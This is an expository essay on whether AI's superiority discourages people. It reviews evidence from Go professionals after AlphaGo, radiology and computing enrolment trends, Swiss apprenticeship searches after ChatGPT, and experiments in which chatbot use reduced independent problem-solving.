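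If performance dropped only in the group compared with AI, that would be evidence for a threat specific to comparison with machines. The problems should be hard and test a skill that participants care about and in which AI's lead is still disputed. Researchers should register these conditions beforehand.

The effect is unlikely to be large. If it matched the 0.14 standard deviations found under realistic conditions, a study would need about 820 people in each group to detect it reliably. The effect could well be smaller, since being human is a weaker group identity than race or gender, and no rival group of people benefits from the comparison. The stereotype might even improve performance. People who believed that an artificial agent had beaten them then improved at reasoning puzzles, provided that they did not feel threatened.

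## What happened to Go players' skill after machines beat them?

Go is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines and compete to surround the most territory. Japan has had professional players for about 500 years, and databases preserve the moves of tournament games. In 2016 and 2017, professionals heard that AI was better than they were, watched it beat their champions, and then began to study with it. These events were months apart, so the recorded moves give some evidence about the effect of each one.

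### AlphaGo and Lee Sedol

In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind laboratory, played five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, a South Korean former world champion. Lee and other experts expected him to win all five, but AlphaGo won four. Hassabis (2026), DeepMind's head, writes in *From games to biology and beyond* that the victory came ten years before many experts had thought possible. In May 2017 AlphaGo beat China's Ke Jie, the world's top-ranked player, who called the program "the God of Go". According to Fortune (2017), DeepMind then retired AlphaGo.

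After his defeat, Lee told reporters, "AlphaGo made me realize that I must study Go more" (Scientific American, *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing*). He retired in November 2019, explaining that even if he became the number one through frantic effort, "there is an entity that cannot be defeated" (CNN, 2019).

Lee's 2016 statement was about an unfamiliar style that he could learn from, while his 2019 statement was about being the best. In expectancy-value terms, he may have always believed he could improve but come to value reaching the top less.

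Lee Sedol had reacted differently to a human champion. When he turned professional at 13, the top player was Lee Chang-ho, whom he calls "truly the AlphaGo of that time" in Asia Business Daily's *Lee Sedol*. He made beating Lee Chang-ho his goal, cried after losing to him in a 2001 final and beat him two years later. People tend to be motivated by models they can hope to match, as Lee Sedol could with Lee Chang-ho but not with AlphaGo. Asia Business Daily reports that in 2024 Lee Sedol said he had stopped enjoying the game, and that people's awe for creativity and originality had faded since AI appeared.

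### Seventy years of moves

One champion's retirement says little about the rest of the profession. Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023), in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, taking up to the first 60 moves of each game. They gave each position to KataGo, a program stronger than any human, and had it choose its own move. KataGo also estimated the chance of winning after its own move and after the player's. The score for the player's move was

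decision quality = 100 − (win rate after KataGo's move − win rate after the player's move)

A player's move is scored as 100 minus the percentage points of winning chance it gives up compared with the move that KataGo, a Go program, would play. If KataGo gives its own move a 52% chance of winning and the player's move 49%, the player scores 97. The average score barely changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after 2016 and 2017.

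To measure novelty, the researchers also found the move at which each game first departed from every earlier game in the database, and subtracted that move's number from 60. A game that becomes new at move 10 scores 50. Scores tend to fall over time because each recorded game leaves fewer unplayed sequences, but they jumped after 2016 and 2017.

The gap in quality between new moves and other moves also shrank, from about 0.61 points to about 0.09. New moves had been worse, but they improved by 1.11 points while other moves improved by 0.60.

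*How does artificial intelligence improve human decision-making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes 749,190 moves, the first 30 in each of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019. Before players had access to a strong program, each move lowered their chance of winning by an average of 2.47 percentage points compared with the program's best move. Afterwards, this average loss shrank by 0.76 points, or about 30%. Moves that lowered a player's chance by ten points or more became a third less common.

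The essayist Henrik Karlsson concluded from a graph of this improvement that the weakest professionals had become better than the strongest players before AI. He corrected this after the writer Gwern pointed out that the line was an average over all players. The narrow band around it showed the uncertainty in that average, not the range of players' abilities, so the graph did not show that the weakest professionals had overtaken the earlier best.

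In Choi's data, players' average scores had a standard deviation of about 0.67 points. If everyone had improved by 0.76 points, a player who started two standard deviations below average would still have ended up almost one standard deviation below the old average. The weakest players improved a little more than the strongest, by up to 49% compared with 45%, so the gap narrowed.

### News of defeat and access to a teacher

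AlphaGo's victory did not in itself make professionals play better. Shin, Kim and Kim (2020), in *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making*, analysed 1.3 million moves by South Korean professionals. The quality of the first 50 moves hardly changed for 19 months after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. It improved after the free program Leela Zero came out in October 2017.

South Korean men must serve in the military for 18 to 24 months before they turn 29, so professional Go players who were serving can be compared with those who were not. Players in the military could enter at most one tournament a month and lacked the time and powerful computers to study with AI. Their moves did not detectably improve. After Leela Zero's release, other players narrowed their gap with AI by 0.28 points more than those in the military did. Military service alone probably does not explain the difference, because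 players who served in 2015, before AlphaGo's victory, did not play detectably worse than those who did not serve.

| South Korean professionals | Had heard that AI was better | Could study with a strong program | Quality of early moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2016 to October 2017 | Yes | Few or none for most of the period | Little change |
| After October 2017, not in the military | Yes | Yes | Clear improvement |
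| After October 2017, in the military | Yes | Rarely | No detectable change |

The soldiers are the closest example in Go of people who hear that AI is superior but do not use it. They must have known that a machine had beaten Lee, and the news neither improved their play nor visibly harmed it. But every South Korean professional had heard the news, so the researchers had no uninformed group for comparison. Nor did they measure hours of study, and a professional can lose motivation long before their moves get worse.

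Choi and colleagues date the start of the improvement to February 2017, when an update made Leela, an earlier program, the first publicly available one stronger than the best human. In their data the gain was small at first and grew by more than a tenth of a point each quarter, which fits players gradually learning to use a new tool. The two teams' start dates differ by eight months, but both teams connect the improvement to a program that players could use at home.

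Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players. In an earlier version of the study by Choi and colleagues, Chinese and South Korean players improved by 0.23 to 0.32 points more than Japanese players. Japan had hosted no AlphaGo match, people there searched for AlphaGo far less, and an expert told the researchers that Japanese players saw Go as an art and were reluctant to use AI. This comparison cannot separate the effect of the news from the effect of learning from the programs, because Japan had less of both. Players' moves also came to match the programs' first choices more often, especially among the young. This is better evidence that they learned from the programs, because news of a defeat would not have taught them those moves.

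It is less clear what players learned from the programs. AlphaGo's published games showed only the moves it had played. With Leela Zero, players could try a move of their own, see how much it reduced their chance of winning and follow the program's reply. Shin and colleagues think that seeing this reasoning improved their play. Karlsson suspects that players may simply have absorbed huge numbers of good moves. A strong amateur replied to Karlsson that players learn both the reasoning and the moves when they follow the program's answers to their own ideas. The data do not show which explanation is right.

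### The teacher had to be stronger

Crazy Stone, a Go program released in 2015, was far weaker than the best professionals, and Choi and colleagues found no improvement in professionals' play after it appeared. More chances to practise against a machine were not enough to make these players better. AI's superiority might have discouraged them, but it also made AI worth studying.

Choi and colleagues describe a similar result in chess over a longer period, from a study by Gaessler and Piezunka of 20,000 players from 1970 to 2000. Western Europeans could buy chess computers from 1977, but Soviet players had no access to them until 1989. The computers helped players who were weaker than the machines, and those with few human training partners benefited most. Much of this improvement came before IBM's Deep Blue beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, so it cannot have been a response to his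 defeat.

Karlsson writes that after 1997 chess became more popular than ever and leading players became more inventive, but gives no figures for either claim. Karlsson also writes that many young grandmasters trained by playing online speed chess for ten hours a day or more, which suggests that a champion's defeat did not stop the next generation from practising.

### Memorised openings

Players could have improved by memorising the programs' openings without understanding them, so Shin and colleagues tested for this in several ways. When they removed the roughly 40% of players' moves that matched KataGo's choice, the remaining moves still improved after 2016. Moves 21 to 50 also improved, and by that stage 99% of games have reached a position that nobody had played before. Players' replies improved too when the opponent had just departed from KataGo's best line. Novelty still rose when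 the researchers added 600,000 AI moves to the database, so that copying one of them no longer counted as original.

Of all the moves, 40% matched KataGo's and could have been memorised. Karlsson's essay says these moves accounted for 40% of the improvement, but the figure doesn't measure how much of the improvement came from them.

The tests make pure memorisation unlikely but don't rule it out. A program such as Leela Zero shows several good moves in each position. A player who memorised its second choice would seem to be thinking independently, because the researchers removed only the moves that matched KataGo's first choice.

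Players also improved mostly in the early part of the game. In the 2020 study, moves 51 to 140 did not improve, although players had the most room to improve there. Choi and colleagues found that younger players' extra gain was 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves and 0.050 over the first 180. The first 30 moves therefore account for about 0.034 of the 0.050 points (0.203 × 30 / 180), or roughly two-thirds of the extra gain.

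Openings also became more alike. *The dual edges of AI* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) examines standard corner patterns, the first eight moves that players exchange in a corner. The four most common made up 8% to 13% of those played before 2017 and as much as 37% afterwards. A standard measure of concentration rose from about 0.005 to 0.05, equivalent to going from 200 equally popular patterns to 20. The best players, perhaps because they understood the new patterns better, converged more than the weakest.

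Games can become more novel and more alike at the same time. Shin's team compared each game with all earlier ones, while Choi's compared the patterns that players used in the same year. If most professionals adopt a pattern that nobody used before 2017, their games differ from earlier games and resemble each other. Players also spent less time on these patterns during games and more on later positions that they could not prepare for.

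### Players who left

If weaker professionals had retired after 2016, average skill would have risen without anyone improving. Both teams guarded against this by comparing each player's moves with their own moves at other times. But this method cannot show how players who left would have played.

The studies show that players who kept playing improved, but they may overstate how well the profession as a whole responded because they exclude those who quit. Suppose two players both score 96. One studies with AI and reaches 98. The other, who would have slipped to 95, loses heart and retires. The data would show a gain of two points, but the average gain would have been half a point if both had kept playing. Lee's retirement is an example of a loss the studies leave out.

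Cheating is a less likely explanation because Choi's data end in 2019, before the pandemic moved many matches online. Shin's 2020 study did detect a 13-year-old professional who used AI in an online match that September and later confessed. The player's moves in that match were much closer to the program's than in 51 other games.

### Morale and style

Evidence about morale comes mostly from individual players. A talk abstract published by the Santa Fe Institute includes the question of why anyone should dedicate their life to Go if AI can show the ultimate strategy. Shin Jin-seo, ranked first in the world in 2020, said that AI gave him "limitless help" with his skills, but that replaying and discussing games with other players had become almost meaningless.

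*How Go players disempower themselves to AI*, by the Go player Ashe Vazquez Nunez, argues that the game's value comes mainly from human drama and engagement. The essay and its discussion suggest that amateurs lose something when they replace a human partner with a program, which is too strong to be good company for playing and reviewing games. If so, players could make better moves but have less reason to play.

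Accounts published for the tenth anniversary of Lee's defeat also describe a loss of originality. Digital Watch's *How AI changed the way Go players think* reports that professionals train daily by reproducing KataGo's moves, and that Shin Jin-seo matches AI's choice more than 37% of the time. That figure is hard to interpret alone, because professionals in the database going back to 1950 matched KataGo on about 40% of their early moves. Griffin's (2026) *A decade after AlphaGo AI trained Go players are all thinking alike* says that creativity is gone, but the evidence on openings doesn't support a claim that strong. Griffin also notes that in 2022 Choi Jeong became the first woman to reach the final of a major international tournament.

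In March 2026 Lee demonstrated a Go program for an AI start-up in the hotel where he had lost to AlphaGo. He said that teaching with AI could make the game easier to take up, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *Can't stop AI in Go*. Neither research team counted amateurs, so their results cannot show whether more or fewer people have taken up the game. The results also don't show whether young people still want to become professionals.

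### Why practice still paid

Professional Go tournaments remained contests between humans, and their rules forbid players to use programs during a game. AI could therefore affect who won prizes only through what players had learned from it beforehand. In 2020, four years after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, Shin Jin-seo earned $920,754 in prize money.

The Elo system, which rates players by their results, shows why this matters for effort. A player's chance of winning is

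chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((rival's rating − player's rating) / 400))

Suppose a professional rated 3,500 gains 50 points from a year of study. Their chance of beating an equally rated human rises from 50% to 57%, while their chance of beating a program rated 5,000 stays at about one in 5,000. If the human rival studies just as hard, the professional's chance against them returns to 50%, and if only the rival studies, it falls to 43%. Competition between humans thus gave professionals a reason to learn from AI even though they could never beat it.

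Players could also get immediate feedback on their own moves from a program at any hour. They were already experts who could understand that feedback, and they had years of evidence that study improved their results. Beginners might respond differently to the same program.

Competition between people needs protection from cheating. In 2020 Chess.com was closing more than 500 accounts a day for cheating, mostly by players who used a chess program. If players cannot trust that their opponents are playing unaided, studying gives them less of an advantage.

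Marta, the translation student, can learn from a machine as Go professionals do. But Go audiences want to see people play, while a client who needs a contract translated may not care whether a person or a machine does it. Literary translation might be closer to Go, since some readers may value the translator's own voice.

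## Do predictions of AI superiority change what people choose to study?

Professional Go players had spent years on the game before a machine beat them, but an 18-year-old choosing a degree can switch subjects without giving up years of work. If she hears that AI will soon do a job better than people and picks another subject, she never acquires the skill, so no test of lost ability would detect the change. It would appear in application and enrolment figures, but those also reflect everything else that students care about.

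### Hinton's advice about radiologists

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist who later won a Nobel Prize, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who interpret X-rays and other scans. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) writes in Fortune that he thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do the work better within five years, or ten at most. A doctor who was in college at the time and went into radiology anyway writes in The New Republic that Hinton also said there were "plenty of radiologists already".

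The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the room, argues that Hinton had the expertise to predict that AI would take over the task of diagnosis, but that whether to stop training people depended on many things outside that expertise. These include how many scans doctors order and how much of a radiologist's day goes on other work.

The prediction has held up better than the advice. Knowable Magazine reports that AI now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance, but that the number of radiologists should still grow by at least 26% over three decades. The Mayo Clinic in Minnesota employs 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. Radiologists in the United States earned an average salary of $571,000 in 2025.

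Many medical students said AI discouraged them from choosing radiology. In a Canadian survey described in HealthExec's *AI causing anxiety for some medical students*, 68% expected AI to reduce demand for radiologists and 29% expected it to replace them. One-sixth of those who would otherwise have ranked radiology first would no longer consider it. AuntMinnieEurope's *U.K. team analyzes medical students' views on AI, radiology* reports that about half of nearly 500 British students were less likely to consider the specialty. Students who had been taught about AI were more likely to consider it, although those who already liked radiology may have been more eager to take such teaching.

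The wording of the question changes how large the effect looks. A student already set on surgery can truthfully say that AI makes radiology less attractive, which would raise the British figure without reducing the number of future radiologists. Researchers asked 463 American students to rank specialties twice, once leaving AI aside and once taking it into account. Radiology came first for 21.4% when they left AI aside and 17.7% when they considered it, according to Health Imaging's *Artificial intelligence deters one-sixth of medical students from pursuing radiology*. The number ranking radiology first fell by about one-sixth, but that drop was less than 4% of all the students surveyed. In *Impact of the Rise of Artificial Intelligence in Radiology*, 9.6% of 281 students said they would change their choice of specialty because of AI, and 57% said they would not.

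Students' early plans are also a poor guide to what they do. Brendan Murphy (2026) reports in *From day 1 to Match Day, these medical student specialty picks stick* that 71% of American medical students change their preferred specialty before they graduate.

Radiology applications rose, contrary to what the surveys suggested. HealthExec reports that applications for diagnostic radiology were 38.8% higher in the 2017–18 cycle than in 2014–15, and that nearly 7% of applicants chose it, the highest share since 2010. Some of the growth was in interventional radiology, where doctors use images to guide procedures. Students may see this branch, which received 607 applications for 133 posts, as safe from AI.

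In *Recent Trends in Diagnostic Radiology Application and Match Rates*, Futela, Malhotra and colleagues found that competition for radiology posts increased sharply between 2016 and 2018, just after Hinton's advice, and then showed no consistent trend. From 2020 to 2025, the number of applicants rose 9.4%, from 1,897 to 2,076, while the number of posts rose 11.3%. Applicants also began applying to more programmes each, so a rise in applications, such as the 38.8%, can overstate the rise in the number of people who wanted the job.

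Other changes made radiology more attractive in those years. HealthExec's article mentions declining interest in primary care and surgery, and radiology's reputation for leaving doctors time for a private life. Applications might have risen even faster without Hinton's prediction, but students did not abandon the specialty in large numbers. In a more recent survey of 401 Canadian students and residents, described by RT Medical, 2.5% said AI had been "extremely influential" in their decision about radiology.

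### Computing students and the first job

Fewer students are choosing computing. The National Student Clearinghouse Research Center's *Preliminary Fall Enrollment Trends* (2026) shows enrolment in computer and information science down 12.4% in a year at four-year American colleges, 12.3% at two-year colleges and 10.4% in graduate programmes. Undergraduate enrolment as a whole rose 0.6%, and health subjects gained 6.2% at four-year colleges, so the fall in computing does not reflect a general loss of interest in studying.

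The graduate figure is harder to interpret. The EDU Ledger's *Fall College Enrollment Holds Steady as Master’s Programs Slide, Clearinghouse Finds* (2026) mentions affordability and new limits on federal loans for graduate students alongside uncertainty about AI. *New, Full-Time Enrollees in Science, Health Grad Programs Dropped 10% Last Year* (Quinn, 2026) reports on a separate National Science Foundation survey, which found that the number of new full-time graduate students in science, engineering and health had already fallen by about 10% between 2024 and 2025. Much of the drop in graduate computing may therefore have causes other than AI.

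Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reports a Gallup poll in which 16% of American students said they had changed their major because of the effect AI might have. The figure was 25% among technology students, but some of them may have moved into the field to learn about AI, rather than out of it.

Computing students surveyed at the University of Toronto were somewhat anxious about AI and their careers, averaging 4.54 on a seven-point scale. They mildly disagreed that they had considered leaving the field, averaging 3.21 (*Job Anxiety in Post-Secondary Computer Science Students Caused by Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The survey could not include anyone who had decided not to enroll because of the same anxiety.

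A student considering programming in 2026 may have heard that AI writes code better than beginners do, and may also know recent graduates who cannot find a first job. Total enrolment cannot show which deters students more, but comparing cities might, because claims about AI reach students everywhere at about the same time while hiring of new programmers varies by city. If weak hiring is the main deterrent, enrolment should fall most where local employers have cut back most. If the claims are the main deterrent, enrolment should fall by similar amounts everywhere. The comparison would be imperfect, because many graduates look for work far from their college and because employers hear the claims too and may hire fewer beginners as a result.

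Radiology is a rough version of this test. Students heard an unusually blunt claim that AI would outperform radiologists, but jobs remained plentiful and applicants kept coming. This suggests that job prospects affect students' choices more than predictions do, although one very highly paid specialty is weak evidence for a general rule.

Some evidence on jobs points the other way. An analysis of LinkedIn profiles and course syllabuses, summarised by EIG, an American policy institute, found that students with degrees highly exposed to AI earned more and got jobs faster after the launch of ChatGPT. A student who left computing because of weak hiring may have been reacting to conditions in one year or one kind of job.

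### Language skills and Swiss apprenticeships

Marta chose translation before she read that machines do it better, but Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter (*This Time It's Different*, 2023) studied teenagers who had not yet chosen an occupation. Most young people in Switzerland start an apprenticeship of three or four years in one of about 240 occupations, and many look for a place the winter before they begin. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, in the middle of that search.

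The researchers used records of searches on the national website for apprenticeship vacancies from January 2021 to June 2023. After allowing for the season, the year, holidays and the popularity of each occupation, they found that searches fell by about 8% after ChatGPT's release, with no such drop in the weeks before. They detected no change in the number of vacancies, so the teenagers were not responding to employers offering fewer places. The teenagers had also had little time to see chatbots replace any graduates.

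The size of the drop depended on which school subjects an occupation required. The table compares the quarter of occupations that require a subject least with the quarter that require it most.

| Subject | Fall in searches where the job requires least of it | Fall where it requires most |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign languages | 6% | 16% |
| Local language | 5% | 15% |
| Mathematics | 13% | 6% |
| Science | 11% | 8% |

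ChatGPT was then much better with words than with numbers, and teenagers seem to have avoided jobs that rely on language. The 16% gap in foreign languages is large, but the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 25%.

These figures come from a before-and-after comparison, so anything else that happened in Switzerland that winter could have contributed. Searches for manual jobs also fell, by 5%, so the researchers had no unaffected group for comparison. Searches don't always lead to contracts, although two of the three researchers had found in earlier work that a rise in searches led to more contracts the following year. The teenagers could also try ChatGPT themselves, so they may have avoided language-heavy jobs because of what they read in the news or because of what the program did with their homework.

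### What experiments with information have found

The same research group later studied which aspects of AI young people want to avoid. In *Generative AI and Career Choices*, Gschwendt, Viarengo and Zöllner (2026) gave 7,285 Swiss adolescents three choices between pairs of training programmes. The programmes differed in monthly pay, the share of tasks done with AI, the risk that technology would replace the whole occupation within five years, and whether employees could expect further training. The researchers used these choices to calculate how much extra pay would make up for an unattractive feature.

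The adolescents wanted 853 Swiss francs more a month, about 12% of a typical salary, to accept a risk of replacement 20 percentage points higher. They wanted only 113 francs more to accept a 20-point increase in the share of work done with AI. When the researchers allowed the effect of AI use to depend on the other features, the adolescents were willing to give up 101 francs for more AI if the risk of replacement stayed the same. Girls wanted more compensation than boys for working with AI, 187 francs compared with 49.

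The adolescents objected far more to a job that AI might take over than to a job that involved AI. This supports the idea that framing matters for career choice, since "AI beats doctors" and "AI helps doctors" suggest different risks of replacement. But the choices were hypothetical, and the researchers stated the risks as facts, whereas newspaper readers have to decide whether to believe such claims.

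Huseynov's *ChatGPT and the Labor Market* (2023) came closer to testing the effect of a news story. In an online experiment lasting about four minutes, 716 American students read either an optimistic or a pessimistic excerpt from an article about ChatGPT and jobs. Before and after reading, they estimated their chance of a starting salary above $59,600 a year, the median for graduates. On average, that estimate fell by about 10% after the pessimistic excerpt and about 4% after the optimistic one. A student who had put the chance at 60% would typically have lowered it to 54% after the pessimistic excerpt, or to just under 58% after the optimistic one.

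Students' expected salaries did not change in either group. Huseynov suggests that students were unsure how AI would affect their pay. No group read a neutral text, so the fall after good news may come partly from answering the same question twice. Huseynov also did not ask whether students would change their major.

Information about automation can make adults more willing to train. Lergetporer, Wedel and Werner (2023), in *Automatability of Occupations, Workers’ Labor-Market Expectations, and Willingness to Train*, surveyed 3,012 German workers in 2022 and told about half of them, chosen at random, how much of their own occupation machines could already do. Most had underestimated it. Among workers in highly automatable occupations, the information raised the average stated likelihood of taking further training by 4.6 percentage points, from 37.6%, and the likelihood of retraining for a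 new career by 5.2 points. It made almost no difference in occupations that are hard to automate. Informed workers also said they would give up a larger share of their wages during training.

Informed workers also worried more about their future, so worry and willingness to learn rose together. But when the researchers offered more details about courses and how to pay for them, informed workers asked for these no more often than the others. The information may have changed what people thought they should do more than what they were about to do. The researchers had also told them only that machines could do the tasks, not that machines were better than they were.

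Actual choices of degree are harder to change. Carrell, Lusher and Rury (2020), in *Major Disappointment*, gave more than 13,000 American undergraduates information about the pay, satisfaction or job match of graduates in different subjects. The information had little effect on their choice of major, even though nearly half of first-year students change their major at some point.

Three registered experiments will test how information about AI affects educational choices. *The Effects of Artificial Intelligence on Career Choice* (Cullen, 2026) describes the largest, which began in June and runs until the end of 2026. The team planned to invite more than 100,000 young Danes and tell them, at random, either that AI improves job opportunities or that it worsens them. Half would also learn how much of the work AI can already do unaided in two fields they were considering. The researchers hope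 to link the answers to official records of what each person then applied for. Because everyone is told one or the other, comparing the two groups will measure the effect of framing, not the effect of hearing about AI at all.

*Adapting to AI* plans to follow undergraduates at a large American state university through their student records until 2036, with a control group that receives unrelated information. *AI Information and High School Students' College Major Choices* examines which majors students in China intend to choose. Neither study has published results.

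### When leaving a skill is reasonable

Economists treat education as an investment. People train if the extra income, together with any enjoyment, is worth more than the fees and the wages they give up while studying. Suppose a translation degree costs Marta €40,000 in fees and lost wages, and translators earn €5,000 a year more than she could earn without it. Over 30 working years, ignoring interest, the degree brings in €150,000, far more than it costs. If machine translation cuts the advantage to €1,000 a year, the degree brings in €30,000, which is less than it costs.

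A student who avoids a field because AI is predicted to surpass people in it may be as motivated as before and work hard at something else, so fewer entrants does not necessarily mean that students are discouraged. To find out, researchers would have to follow the students who avoided the field and see whether they put less effort into what they chose instead.

How certain the forecast sounds also matters. Let *p* be the probability, in the student's judgement, that the forecast is right. The expected gain from the degree is then

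150,000 − 120,000*p*

and this exceeds the cost of €40,000 unless *p* is above about 92%. A student who thinks the forecast has a 60% chance of coming true should still enrol, while one who believes that it is "completely obvious" should not. When experts sound surer than they have reason to be, they can turn away people who would have been right to train.

A claim that AI will be better than people at one occupation, such as translation, gives them a reason to choose another. A claim that AI will soon be better at everything does not, because if the rewards for every skill fall together, translation is still as good a choice relative to the alternatives as it was before. Sweeping claims are therefore more likely to reduce the incentive to train at all than to move people between subjects.

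### What schools teach most easily

The argument so far depends on students choosing freely among skills that schools teach equally well. Peterson (2025) argues in *Training for Obsolescence?* that schools may steer them towards the wrong skills. AI tutors work best on skills with clear procedures and answers that a computer can check, which are also the skills in which AI replaces workers soonest. Peterson's example is programming, where the technology that helps beginners learn to code also does the routine coding that beginners once did for pay.

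Peterson compares two imaginary planners who divide students' time between skills. One considers only that AI has made a skill faster to teach, and so gives it more hours. The other also anticipates that AI will lower the wage for that skill. Their timetables differ more as AI spreads, and the first planner gives too much of students' time to skills that AI will soon perform. The loss is greater if students build persistence by struggling with hard problems, because schools rarely measure persistence and AI tutoring removes some of the struggle.

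To check the central assumption, Peterson asked 20 educators how much AI would improve the teaching of various skills, and used language models to rank the same skills by how replaceable AI would make them. The two rankings agreed moderately across 90 skills (Kendall's tau = 0.377). Leaving ties aside, in about 69% of pairs, the skill whose teaching AI would improve more was also ranked as more replaceable.

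The evidence is limited because each educator rated eight skills, giving fewer than two ratings per skill. The ranking of replaceable skills also depends on what language models learned from public discussion, as Peterson acknowledges. It may partly measure which skills people have claimed AI will take over, rather than which ones it will.

If Peterson is right, students who avoid programming may be correcting their schools' mistake. They may also be leaving too early. Peterson considers a case in which AI raises the value of basic and advanced coding but lowers the value of intermediate skill. In that case, a student who hears only that AI codes better than people might skip the basics even though they had become more valuable.

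### How a wrong forecast can cause a shortage

Training takes years, so the number of new professionals today depends on what students believed years ago. Suppose hospitals need 100 new radiologists a year, there are 100 training posts, and training takes five years. An alarming forecast then leads 30% of applicants to do something else, and the effect lasts three years. The number who start training is the smaller of the number of applicants and the number of posts.

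If the forecast deters 30% of applicants for 100 radiology training posts a year, a pool of 150 falls to 105 and every post is still filled, so the forecast changes who becomes a radiologist but not how many do. A pool of 110 falls to 77, leaving 23 posts unfilled each year. Hospitals don't notice until the first smaller group finishes training five years later, and by the eighth year they are 69 radiologists short. They raise pay and students return, but the first of those students need five more years to qualify.

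If too many students return to a field at once, a surplus of workers follows and pay falls again. Economists call this a cobweb cycle, and it can start whenever students assume that current pay will last. A forecast of AI superiority can start it even when pay has not changed.

Marit Health, a company with a blog on doctors' pay, argues that Hinton's prediction caused the present shortage of radiologists because medical students believed it and stopped applying. But by its own account, applications were lowest in 2015, a year before Hinton spoke. They have grown since then. Limits on the number of training posts and a steady rise in scans explain the shortage better. If medical schools and hospitals had followed Hinton's advice and closed training posts, the number of applicants would not have mattered, and The Decoder thinks the consequences for patients could have been severe.

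Experts also do harm if they play down a real change, because students then spend years on a skill that few employers will want by the time they finish. A Swiss apprentice, for example, could spend four years training for a job that has largely disappeared by the end. The apprentice would bear most of the loss alone, whereas a shortage of radiologists harms patients who had no part in the decision.

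## Does using AI erode persistence and skill?

A student who does enrol in translation will probably study with AI. Most of the evidence people cite for a loss of skill concerns this kind of use. In the typical experiment, people work with an AI system, lose access to it and then take a test alone. Nobody tells them that AI is better than they are, so any harm comes from using AI rather than from hearing that claim.

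### Fractions with a chatbot, then without

*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised trials with 1,222 people in the United States. In the first, 354 people worked through 15 fraction problems, which ranged from simple ones such as 5/6 − 1/3 to ones with three steps. For the first 12 problems, 191 of the participants had a chat window with OpenAI's GPT-5. The chatbot already had each problem and its solution, so participants could get the solution by typing "answer?". The window then disappeared, and everyone did the last three problems alone.

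Participants could skip any problem. They earned the same amount however well they did and had no penalty for wrong answers, so Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign that someone had stopped trying.

While they had access to the chatbot, its users solved more problems and skipped fewer than the people working alone, but they did worse after losing access. The table shows results for the last three questions in each trial.

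| Trial | People analysed | Solved: had used AI | Solved: never had AI | Skipped: had used AI | Skipped: never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first trial | 305 | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second trial | 585 | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first trial has a serious flaw. To keep only people who could do basic fractions, the researchers dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems. This removed weak participants from the control group, where 43 of 163 people left the sample, some of them for failing an attention check. In the AI group, people who knew nothing about fractions could pass by copying the chatbot's answers, and only 6 of 191 left. At the control group's rate, about 50 would have left, so the AI group probably kept some 44 people whom the same filter would have removed from the control group.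 If those 44 solved one in ten of the final problems and everyone else did as well as the control group, the AI group would have solved 59% without any harm from using AI, so the flaw alone could explain nearly the whole gap.

Liu and colleagues saw the problem and fixed it in the second trial, with 667 people. They gave everyone three easy problems before the chatbot appeared and excluded those who solved none. Similar shares of the two groups then dropped out, about 12% and 13%. In case losing a side panel was enough to discourage people, the control group also had one, with worked solutions, which disappeared before the last three problems. The control group had already seen those solutions, though, so losing the panel took much less away from them than losing the chatbot took from the other group. The gap in problems solved shrank from 17 points to 6, or 0.20 standard deviations. The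 gap in skipping shrank to 3 points, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in four.

In the third trial, 201 people answered reading questions like those on American college entrance tests. Those who had used AI solved fewer questions on their own and skipped more, both by about 0.42 standard deviations. The researchers also counted answers given in under five seconds as skips, because nobody could have read the texts in that time.

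The evidence that people solved fewer problems on their own is stronger than the evidence that they gave up more easily. The reading trial clearly shows a loss of persistence, but the better of the two fraction trials does not. Skipping is also an imperfect measure of motivation, because someone who has just let a chatbot do 11 problems has had less practice, so they find the next one harder and have more reason to skip it.

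Liu and colleagues offer two explanations for the loss of persistence. People who get answers from a chatbot in seconds may come to expect all problems to go that quickly, so working alone feels slow. And people who never struggle may never find out what they can do, which would weaken their self-efficacy. The second explanation resembles the helplessness that Cui and Khan think students can learn from easy success. The trials tested neither explanation. Each session lasted about 15 minutes and the test followed immediately, so the effect might have worn off within hours.

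### Answers and hints

At the end of the second trial, the researchers asked the AI group how they had used the chatbot. Most had asked it for answers, and the loss was concentrated among them.

| How people used the chatbot | Share of the AI group | Solved alone | Skipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly for answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not at all | 12% | 89% | 7% |
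| Control group, no chatbot | – | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, but they chose to ask for hints, and people who choose differently may differ in other ways. In the third row, people who ignored the chatbot worked alone, as the control group did, yet their solve rate was 12 points higher, so abler or keener people must have been more likely to ignore it. The same sorting may explain part of the difference between people who asked for hints and people who asked for answers. The groups did not differ detectably on the opening problems, but three easy sums are a weak test of skill with fractions.

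Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) tested whether hints protect learning in mathematics classes at Turkish high schools. They assigned some students to practise with ordinary GPT-4 and others with a version that gave teacher-designed hints and withheld the solutions. Those who used ordinary GPT-4 did worse in later work without it, and the version with hints reduced this harm.

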